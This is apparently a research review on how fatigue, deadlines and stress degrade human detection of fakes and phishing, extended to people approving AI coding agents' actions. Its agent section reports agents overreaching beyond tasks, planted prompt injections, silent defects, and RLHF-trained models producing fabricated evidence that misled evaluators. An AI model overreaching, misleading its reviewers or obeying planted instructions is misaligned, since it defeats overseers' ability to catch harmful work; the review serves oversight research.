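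The researchers also did not assign anyone to sleep badly, so low mood or anxiety could explain both the poor sleep and the errors. The insomnia group did not even report more daytime sleepiness than the others. More worryingly, poor sleepers were no less confident overall, and those with insomnia were more confident in their wrong answers than normal sleepers were in theirs. An organisation that asks for a second opinion only when the first reviewer is unsure would miss such errors.

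A simulated baggage-screening study comes closer to showing cause. In *Effects of night work and sleep loss on threat detection performance on a simulated luggage screening task*, Basner and colleagues (2008) kept 24 people awake for 35 hours and repeatedly had them look for guns and knives in X-ray images. The participants became worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. However, they were not professional screeners, and threats were far more common in the task than at an airport.

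Radiologists become less accurate over an ordinary working day, even without losing sleep. Krupinski and colleagues (2010), in *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, had 40 radiologists look for fractures before and after a day of reading scans. Their AUC (the chance of picking the abnormal case from a pair) fell from 0.885 to 0.852. If both evidence curves are normal and equally wide, d′ is √2 × z(AUC), so it fell from about 1.70 to 1.48. Their eyes also focused less accurately at close range after work. The mammogram specialists showed no significant loss of sensitivity, but that study followed them within sessions rather than before and after a day's work.

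### Why a deadline lowers sensitivity

One common model of quick decisions assumes that a viewer collects small, noisy pieces of evidence and answers once the total points clearly enough one way. A deadline makes her answer before then. If every moment of looking adds an independent piece of evidence, the average difference between fakes and genuine items grows in proportion to the time t, while the random variation grows in proportion to √t. Dividing the first by the second gives

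d′ ∝ √t

so halving the viewing time should lower d′ by about 29%.

Time pressure hurts real viewers of AI-generated images much less than the √t rule predicts. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) randomly varied how long each image stayed on screen. After one second, people correctly judged 72% of both AI-generated and real images, a d′ of about 1.17. After five seconds, both figures were 77%, a d′ of about 1.48. Accuracy on real images then levelled off, but accuracy on AI-generated images reached 82% at 20 seconds, for a d′ of about 1.65, compared with the 5.2 that the √t rule would have predicted.

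Viewers therefore get most of the evidence from the first glance, and later looks partly repeat it. The extra seconds help mostly with the more deceptive fakes. At one second, people did worse than chance on 43% of the AI-generated images, compared with 17% at 20 seconds. A moderator with a strict quota will probably still catch crude fakes, so her manager may not notice a problem until someone sends a more convincing one.

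Studies that only record response times are less informative. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people took an average of 7.3 seconds per image, and their fast answers were close to chance while their slower ones were more accurate. But people who answer fast may also care less, so the extra time may not explain the extra accuracy.

Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, tested a limit on reading time in daily life. For two weeks, 110 people received three news items a day on their phones. Each was an original headline, an AI paraphrase, or a version to which GPT-4 had added false information. On about half of the occasions, chosen at random, the text disappeared after seven seconds, but people had unlimited time to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5.

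Without the limit, the model's estimated ratings were 3.65 for true news and 2.56 for false news. With it, they were 3.59 and 2.77, so the gap shrank by a quarter. Only the change for false news was significant. As with the two-second clips described earlier, less exposure mainly made fakes look more genuine. Participants were judging whether the news was true, and some of the true items were also written by AI, so the study concerns AI-generated misinformation rather than the ability to recognise AI writing.

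### Deadlines with emails, headlines and faces

Experiments without AI-generated material show an effect in the same direction and allow a better estimate of its size. Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, had 224 people sort 36 emails, half of them phishing. Those told to finish within five minutes had a d′ of 1.00, compared with 1.19 for those who worked at their own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes. Under the √t rule, this reduction in time should have lowered d′ to between about 0.7 and 0.8. The actual drop was smaller, and some of it may have come from lapses, since people who run short of time can rush through the last few emails without reading them.

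Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023) also found higher sensitivity under lower time pressure in two further experiments with 191 people each, reported in *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails*. Bias depended on how many phishing features an email contained.

The largest experiment separated sensitivity from criterion most clearly. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, showed 760 Americans 16 true and 16 false headlines. Half the participants had six seconds to answer and the rest had no limit. The deadline reduced discrimination from 1.44 to 1.17, on a scale equivalent to d′, but hardly changed bias. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.7% to 69.6%, but harsher limits could do more damage, since people without a deadline typically took just 6.9 seconds.

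Deadlines at a border are looser for each traveller but apply to the whole queue, so an officer can spend longer on a difficult face and make up the time on easy ones. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, imitated this by showing participants a picture of the remaining queue and a gauge whose needle moved into a red zone when they fell behind. The target ranged from an average of ten seconds per pair of faces down to two, and half the pairs showed two different people.

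In the first experiment, 20 students worked under increasing time pressure and 20 under decreasing time pressure. Sensitivity was lowest in both groups when they worked fastest. By the last block, both groups had also become biased towards answering "same person", although one was then working at its fastest and the other at its slowest. So time pressure lowered sensitivity, while time on the task raised the criterion for reporting an impostor.

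In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) made the task more realistic by using old student ID photographs and very few impostors. In the first experiment, 80 students saw 200 pairs that included 15 impostors, and their sensitivity was lower when the target time was four or two seconds than when it was ten. In the second, 60 students saw 200 pairs that included 16 impostors, and received prompts such as "go faster!" when they fell behind. Their sensitivity was lower at four seconds than at six, and this time their criterion for reporting an impostor was also higher.

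Time pressure raised error rates by only 5 to 7 percentage points overall. Time on the task did more harm. Over the first experiment, the share of impostors that students caught fell from 74% to 53%, while false alarms fell from 34% to 19%. These rates give a nearly constant d′ (1.06 and 0.95) and a c that rose from −0.12 to 0.40. Hiring more airport staff to shorten queues may therefore help less than expected if each officer still checks faces for hours. But each student saw only three or four impostors per block, so the estimates of individual criteria are rough.

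A deadline might raise the criterion mainly when fakes are rare, because a viewer with less evidence should rely more on how rare fakes are. By the earlier formula for the accuracy-maximising criterion, a fall in d′ from 1.2 to 1.0 raises the best criterion from 1.16 to 1.39 at 20% prevalence, but makes no difference when half the items are fake. This explanation fits both the absence of a shift with equal numbers of true and false headlines and the shift with rare impostors. However, there was no significant shift in Fysh and Bindemann's first experiment, so the explanation needs a direct test.

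People who check identities often have to read details as well as compare faces. Bindemann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people matched faces less accurately with a six-second limit than with a 15-second limit, but only when they also had to check details such as an age, a height or an address. Remote identity checks for bank accounts combine both tasks, so a time target based on looking at the face alone would be too short.

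### Acute stress

An alarming phone call produces a different state from a tight quota. The body releases adrenaline and noradrenaline within seconds, and the hormone cortisol rises over the following minutes. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, people perform poorly when activity in the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline, is either very low or very high. They disengage when it is very low, and when it is very high they are highly engaged but less selective, and an urgent or emotional stimulus can override their original goal. An employee may stop listening for oddities in the director's voice because the caller has just told him about a crisis.

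Experiments on face matching suggest that anxiety can affect perception too. In *Acute anxiety impairs accuracy in identifying photographed faces* (2013), Attwood and colleagues had volunteers breathe air enriched with carbon dioxide, which makes most people anxious for a few minutes. The volunteers matched faces less accurately than when they breathed ordinary air. The experiment was small, and physical discomfort may have distracted them as much as the anxiety did.

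Stress should lower the criterion if a person fears being robbed, which gives them reason to report more, and raise it if they fear an angry superior, which gives them reason to report less. In the formula with costs, doubling the perceived cost of a false alarm raises the best criterion by ln(2)/d′. For a clerk with a d′ of 1.2 and no initial bias, the criterion rises by 0.58 and her hit rate falls from 73% to 51%. An impersonator who makes her afraid of offending the real director can therefore escape detection more often without improving the fake. The calculation gives the criterion that would best suit her interests, and real people may shift less.

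### Does a fraudster's urgency work?

A demand to act immediately could exploit all of this, because it shortens the inspection, frightens the victim and makes checking seem not worth the delay. But the researchers set the deadlines in the experiments above, whereas a fraudster's deadline works only if the victim accepts it. Evidence that time pressure harms judgement therefore does not yet show that urgent wording does.

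Studies of real scams offer suggestive evidence at best. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) surveyed 91 people, 37 of whom had encountered a suspicious job offer, and found that everyone who paid had been pressed to act quickly. With so few cases, chance could play a large part. Scammers may also put more pressure on people who already seem likely to pay, and people who paid may remember the pressure better than those who didn't.

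People who have time to think about an urgent message disagree about whether the urgency makes it more convincing. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) interviewed 25 people about personalised fraudulent texts. Of the eight who mentioned urgency, two said it made them more likely to click, while most of the others said it put them off. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to explain which AI-written phishing emails they found most and least convincing. Of the workers' mentions of urgency as a strength or weakness, 52.4% were positive and 47.6% negative. But these workers knew that every email was simulated phishing, and nobody's money or job was at risk.

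The security-training company KnowBe4's *The ‘Urgency Trap’* (2026) tells readers to treat time pressure as their biggest warning sign. In its poll, 34% of people named pressure to act quickly as the main sign of a fraudulent email, ahead of unknown senders at 23%. The poll shows that many people know the advice, but not that they follow it when a caller is waiting, or that urgency makes fraud more successful. The advice may still be good, because urgency can be a useful clue to fraud even if it doesn't make the fraud more likely to succeed.

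Field experiments can measure behaviour instead of opinions by sending simulated phishing to people who do not expect it. Sommestad and Karlzén pooled 48 papers in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* and found that, on average, 21% of people fell for the messages. To isolate the effect of urgency, an experiment has to send the same request with a deadline to some randomly chosen employees and without one to others.

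Research reviewed in *Can You Tell It's AI?* found that people often comply with scam calls even while voicing suspicion. That research mostly involved human callers, but scammers using cloned voices could plausibly exploit the same reluctance to hang up. Better hearing or a lower criterion would not help an employee who already suspects the caller, but a fixed rule to call back on a known number would at least give him an excuse to end the call.

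### The dispute over decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions tires people, so they increasingly choose the easy default. For a moderator, the default would be to judge content real. Much of the idea's fame comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), in which Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at its end, then returned to about 65% after a food break.

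However, the order of the cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last and seldom won parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016), Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that scheduling could account for a good part of the decline without any change in how the judges decide. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will leave mostly short refusals for the end.

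Large tests have also found little support for the broader theory that self-control draws on a limited store. One preregistered replication by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, and another by 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants found 0.06. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025) found no sign of decision fatigue in medical judgements by Swedish telephone nurses.

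The closest test for phishing is Xu and Rajivan's (2026) *Eye Tracking Study to Analyze Context Encoding During Phishing Decision Making*. In it, 48 students solved either two or 20 counting puzzles before handling 50 emails. Students found the longer set more demanding and frustrating, but it had no significant effect on their sensitivity or criterion. Gohsen and colleagues likewise found that light mental load had no systematic effect on how people judged cloned voices.

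Xu and Rajivan did find that the criterion rose from 0.79 in the first half of the emails to 0.90 in the second, just short of significance (p = 0.057). For someone with a d′ of 1.2, that rise would lower the hit rate from about 42% to 38%. They suggest that fatigue may be responsible, but students could equally have become bored or learned what mix of emails to expect. Twenty simple puzzles are also less tiring than a day's work, so the result is evidence against the idea that judgement drains quickly but provides little evidence about exhaustion.

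| State | Likely change | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | More lapses, slower answers and probably lower sensitivity; no consistent shift in criterion | Strong for lapses in simple tasks, limited for faces and baggage, none with AI fakes |
| Deadline | Modestly lower sensitivity; perhaps a higher criterion when fakes are rare | Strong for emails and headlines, with support from AI-generated images and news; weak for the criterion |
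| Acute stress | Lower accuracy; the criterion could move either way | Weak, and none with AI fakes |
| Many earlier decisions | Little or no general loss of judgement | Fairly strong against a general effect; one small phishing experiment |

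## Reviewing the work of AI agents

Unlike a moderator judging strangers' clips, a person who supervises an AI agent judges the work of her own tool, and she usually wants it to keep working. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to speed up a slow web page. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on her computer. It waits for her to approve or refuse some of these actions, and at the end she decides whether to accept the code. In both decisions, the signal is now a harmful action or defective work. Refusing it is a hit, approving it is a miss, and refusing something safe is a false alarm.

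Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that a person overseeing an agent she uses has to watch for trouble while trying to get her own work done. The agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than she can read them. Almost all of these are safe, so she has as much reason to lean towards approval as a clerk who has never dealt with a cloned voice. Refusing also delays her work immediately, while the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and may come weeks later.

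Bad work can also look competent. A face swap may have a visible seam along the jaw, but a billing program that ignores refunds can be as neatly written as one that handles them. To find the fault, the developer has to work out what the program should do and compare that with what it does, which is much of the work she had hoped to avoid.

### Mistakes and deception

Harmful work from an agent need not involve deception. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

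- The agent is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve in order to finish the task.
- It makes an honest mistake, for example about whether other people share the files it is about to delete.
- Someone has planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads.
- The model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic wrote that it did not see the last of these in practice, and it traced the past incidents it described to overeagerness.

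The studies below measured how people handle mistakes, overreach, planted dangers and persuasive wrong answers. None of them tested an agent that deceived its reviewer on its own initiative. Such an agent would presumably be harder to catch, so these hit rates probably overstate how often people would catch one.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many routine ones. It can have causes other than tiredness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. A user who has seen only safe requests may also have raised her criterion for rejecting a request, as people do in other tasks when targets are rare and they notice each false alarm.

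According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users refuse only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. On its own, that figure is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would also refuse 3% of prompts if 3% were bad. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, since it shows that users do reject some requests. But people can reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, and few people have preferences about a command that lists the files in a folder.

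Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the computer's operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 3% refusal rate therefore excludes many of the requests that users found most tiresome.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports involved both). These counts cannot give a miss rate, because people rarely file a report when a reviewer has prevented the damage. They do show that some approvals fail because the reviewer lacks evidence. A well-rested reviewer will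 not do much better than a tired one if the prompt doesn't reveal what a command will do.

Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords, without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

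Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that cautious developers both read diffs and look at prompts.

Many of these developers find supervision tiring, although 83% said agents reduced their workload. Nearly two-thirds rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. One wrote that moving from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week". The survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether the demanding work made developers miss anything.

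### One dangerous command in each session

The largest direct test is an experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew as a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the purpose and approved or refused its requests as they went along. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing harmful.)

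Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it accounts for a minority of the misses. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved a command that should have alarmed them. They may have formed the habit of approving within a few prompts, or they may not have cared much, since they were working on a practice project and had no files of their own to lose. Developers on real projects, who have more to lose, might do better. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual.

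Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who reach 50 prompts quickly may be people who tend to click through them, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned when the command appeared. It also does not give the number of testers at each stage, but the published rates limit how large the late group could be. If the refusal rate stayed between 5% and 17%, an overall rate of 13.6% means that at most 28% of the testers, about 300 people, saw the command after 50 or more prompts. The late rate is therefore based on about 15 refusals at most. A real decline is still likely unless the late group was very small, but the true late rate could easily be 3% or 8%.

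Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. It published the result in an announcement that an automated reviewer would replace most of these prompts, and poor human performance strengthens the case for that change. This is a reason to want an independent replication, though the failure was so large that a slanted analysis probably doesn't explain all of it.

The most important gap is that Anthropic published no false-alarm rate, without which nobody can calculate the testers' sensitivity or criterion.

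### What the false alarms could reveal

A rough calculation shows why the missing rate matters. Suppose the testers refused 3% of safe prompts early in a session, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of all kinds. With a hit rate of 17%, z(H) is −0.95 and z(F) is −1.88, so d′ is 0.93 and c is 1.42. The table shows how refusals of safe prompts should have changed under three explanations for the later fall in hits to 5%.

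| Stage and explanation | Dangerous commands refused | Safe commands refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, lower sensitivity | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late, higher criterion | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Late, about 70% of prompts approved unread | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |

The row for lower sensitivity assumes that the tester keeps the same cut-off, so her false alarm rate stays at 3% and the calculated c rises. If c had stayed at 1.42, she would have refused about 8% of dangerous commands even with no sensitivity at all, so lower sensitivity alone could not have explained a fall to 5%.

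In the last row, she reads 30% of the prompts as carefully as before and approves the rest, so both rates fall to about 30% of their earlier values.

We cannot tell from the published data which of these explanations is right, and more than one may be. Out of 1,000 safe prompts late in a session, testers would refuse about 30 if they had lost sensitivity, 5 if they had raised their criterion and 9 if they had stopped reading. A few hundred prompts would be enough to distinguish lost sensitivity from the other two. Distinguishing a raised criterion from not reading would take about 3,000, and more if testers differ widely. Over a thousand testers took part, and some answered more than 50 prompts, so enough responses may already have been collected.

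The 3% false-alarm rate borrowed from ordinary users is uncertain because some of their refusals are not false alarms. They sometimes refuse a prompt because it really is dangerous or because they have changed their minds. If testers refused only 1% of safe prompts early on, their d′ would have been 1.37 instead of 0.93.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports both rates, though for much shorter sessions. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, errands and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. This scripted overreach resembles overeagerness more than deception.

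The 34 people who had to approve or refuse each action refused 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the necessary actions. They could tell the two apart fairly well (d′ of about 1.8) and leaned towards approval (c of about 0.66). They refused 68% of the overreach excluding one debatable item, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved.

These people did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the comparison is unfair. They read plain-language descriptions of everyday actions, more than a third of which were overreach, and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

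Yan's other two groups received fewer prompts, which should help if the number of prompts is what dulls attention. In one group of 44 people, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten actions, including all the overreach, for the person to review. These people blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than those who reviewed every action. The other group, of 35 people, first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask". They then saw about 11 prompts each and approved 67% of the overreach they were shown, compared with 40% among those who reviewed every action.

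It is unclear why the rule-writers were so lenient. People who had chosen "never" for an action did not see it again, so the prompts went disproportionately to those with looser standards. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the rule-writers also blocked less overreach in total, even counting what their rules stopped. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. All three groups reported feeling in control. At least in short sessions, showing people fewer prompts did not make them examine the remaining ones more closely.

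### Silent defects

A reviewer who notices a dangerous command can refuse it in a moment, but finding an error in finished work can take much longer, especially if it is a silent defect, meaning one that passes the visible checks.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent and six small programming tasks, split into two rounds of three. In each round the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed its automatic checks. The researchers had planted the defects, so the experiment measured how people handle plausible errors, not deception. They had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee a correct program.

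One task was to calculate a customer's balance from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The agent's program ignored refunds. Rerunning the task's own example would not reveal this error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. The rates depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task, so they are weak evidence of how often people miss errors in general. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people.

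Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people had done in each task, which makes it possible to see where the 43 misses arose.

| What happened | Misses |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
| General checks only, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A test for some other plausible problem | 5 |
| A test that exposed the defect, but the person didn't realise it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

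Only the first six misses look like lapses. In most of the others, people did check, but their tests would have given the same result whether or not the defect was there. In signal detection theory, the curves for sound and defective work overlap almost completely under such a test. Urging these reviewers to pay more attention might only have led them to repeat the same test.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into making and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that people would have fixed the defects they missed if they had spent another five minutes.

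In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), reviewers rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident about the programs they had judged correctly, so seeking a second opinion only when reviewers were unsure would miss most of these errors, as with the people with insomnia who matched faces.

Participants did better in the second round, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. Their checks exposed the defect more often, and they more often understood what they saw, although they did not check more often. Some of this may be practice. The results probably also worked as a warning, since one participant said that failing a task they had felt good about made them suspect a trap.

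A visible failure may have had a similar but briefer effect. When a silent defect immediately followed a program that had failed its checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people vigilant and that a single success is enough to undo this.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and a 95% interval for one success in 11 runs from near zero to about 41%. Participants also caught about the same share of silent defects before seeing a visible failure (39%) as after (40%). If failures sharpened their attention, they should have done better overall on the tasks that followed one. The contrast may be due more to an unusually bad result in the small group than to a good one in the other.

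### Wrong answers that win approval

Silent defects can arise by accident, but training could also produce answers whose errors are hard for people to see. Many language models learn partly from human ratings. People rate a sample of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters overlook some kinds of error, the training may favour answers that contain those errors.

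Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that are now several generations old. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The table compares judgments of the models' output before and after training for approval. The paper's "false positives" are wrong answers that someone accepted, which are called misses here.

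| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All judgments in error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Stories, general user preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models had hardly become more accurate. The evaluators spent as long on the new answers as on the old ones, so lapses of attention are unlikely to explain why they approved more wrong answers. A greater readiness to approve doesn't seem to be enough to explain it either, because the evaluators would also have rejected fewer correct answers, which would have offset many of the extra misses. But their total error rate rose by 7 to 16 percentage points, so they had probably become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

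The trained models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Wen and colleagues had not instructed the models to mislead anyone and presented the effect as an unintended result of ordinary training.

Later work casts doubt on whether this training was ordinary. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* examined the code and found that the reward model never received the stories. The language model received only the beginnings, which were not enough to work out the answer for 86% to 88% of the questions. It could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. The blog post also repeated one of the three set-ups with a newer model and full stories. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy.

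According to ICLR Blogposts, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators cannot check everything either. The reviewers did not repeat the tests with people, so the human results are still good evidence that some wrong answers are much harder than others to catch in a few minutes. However, they are weak evidence that normal training produces such answers.

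Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which overseers approve work without examining it, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training then favours confident, easily skimmed output that is harder to oversee. A reviewer who approves a program without reading it resembles a reward model that has never seen the story, since neither can reward accuracy. If that comparison is fair, approval fatigue could make later models' mistakes harder to spot as well as letting today's through. No study seems to have shown this.

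Experiments on persuasion only partly support this concern. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training a misaligned model on persuasive examples increased its effect on people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage of training on preferences between answers did not increase the effect. The models' task was to persuade, and the researchers measured changes in attitude rather than whether people missed errors.

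An assistant's record may matter as much as its training. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that assistants that had been helpful earlier were more persuasive than unhelpful ones, but no more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones. This is close to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's verdict without weighing other evidence. A reviewer has some reason to trust an agent that has been right 50 times in a row, but can't tell from that record which of its next 50 actions, if any, will be bad.

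### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and border control. A coding agent that speeds up a web page would not normally count as high-risk.

According to the summary by Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse what the system has done.

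The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations should check the current amended text before relying on these dates.

The article sets no minimum hit rate. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether a person can realistically do it at every decision. The testers who approved a dangerous command after 50 prompts could have refused it by pressing a button.

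Awareness of the danger may not help much either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make anyone careless, and developers who hand over more of their work may hear of more problems. But the result gives no reason to expect that training developers about automation bias will make them read approval prompts.

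## Measuring the decline in a working team

Anthropic had planted a dangerous command itself, so it knew that 86% of its testers had approved it. An organisation that only keeps records of ordinary work can't tell how many fakes its moderators miss. A moderator who misses a fake logs it as a genuine clip, and nobody learns otherwise unless someone complains.

One way around this is to plant test items, which are known fakes or errors, in the normal flow of work and see whether reviewers catch them. Airports have added images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage for more than 20 years. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in the output of AI agents, but their position paper did not test the idea. No team that checks for synthetic media appears to have published results from such tests, so most of what follows applies lessons from airports and laboratories to a new task.

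### Setting up the test

The organisation first has to decide what counts as a fake. A genuine speech with an AI-dubbed translation could be classed as real or fake, as could a real face behind a beauty filter. If reviewers define fakes differently, their criteria will seem to differ for reasons unrelated to tiredness. A team that supervises agents similarly has to decide which actions count as harmful, such as whether reading a file of passwords is harmful if the agent does nothing with them.

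Someone then collects known fakes, along with genuine clips from similar sources, and mixes both into the queue at random times. Without the genuine clips, reviewers could identify a fake from any sign that it came from the test collection. Each test clip should appear early in the shift for half of the reviewers and late for the other half, so that the harder clips are not concentrated at either end. No reviewer should see the same clip twice. The software also has to intercept test items after review, so that a missed fake never reaches the public and an approved test command is not carried out.

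For each answer, the system should record the time since the start of the shift and since the last break, the response time, the resolution of the clip, the device, and whether the sound was on. Otherwise the team can mistake the effects of poor picture quality for fatigue. If evening uploads come mostly from phones, for example, reviewers will catch fewer fakes in the evening even if they have just started work.

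### From counts to d′ and c

Suppose a reviewer judges 20 fakes and 200 genuine clips early in her shifts, and the same numbers late in them.

| Period | Hits | False alarms | Corrected hit rate | Corrected false-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 15 of 20 | 2 of 200 | 73.8% | 1.24% | 2.88 | 0.80 |
| Late | 10 of 20 | 0 of 200 | 50.0% | 0.25% | 2.81 | 1.40 |

The usual formulas fail on the late results because the false-alarm rate is zero and z(0) is minus infinity. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of fakes and genuine clips. The late false-alarm rate becomes 0.5/201, or 0.25%. With the correction, d′ hardly changes between the early and late results and c rises by 0.60, so nearly all of the decline appears to be in the criterion.

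Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared this log-linear correction with a common alternative that changes only rates of exactly 0% or 100%. He simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination of sensitivity, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear correction's average d′ was always too low, but it was usually closer to the true value than the alternative's, which could be too high or too low. The choice matters when counts are small. In the example above, the alternative would make d′ fall from 3.00 to 2.81, nearly three times the drop in the table.

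The log-linear correction also lowers d′ more when there are fewer items. With four times as many clips and the same early rates, d′ would be 2.97 instead of 2.88. A team that plants more items in the morning than in the evening could therefore measure a small decline even if its ability to detect fakes hasn't changed.

More seriously, a single answer can change the result. If the reviewer had wrongly reported just one of the 200 genuine clips late in her shifts, her late d′ would have been 2.43. A rough 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 1.2. Even the rise in c could just about be due to chance.

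### How many test items a team needs

To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of items needed in each period is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling a 73% hit rate from a 60% one takes about 200 fakes in each period, early and late. If 1% of clips are fake and the team plants none of its own, it would have to review about 20,000 clips per period and later find out which ones were fake. At 12 seconds each, that is about 67 hours of viewing per period.

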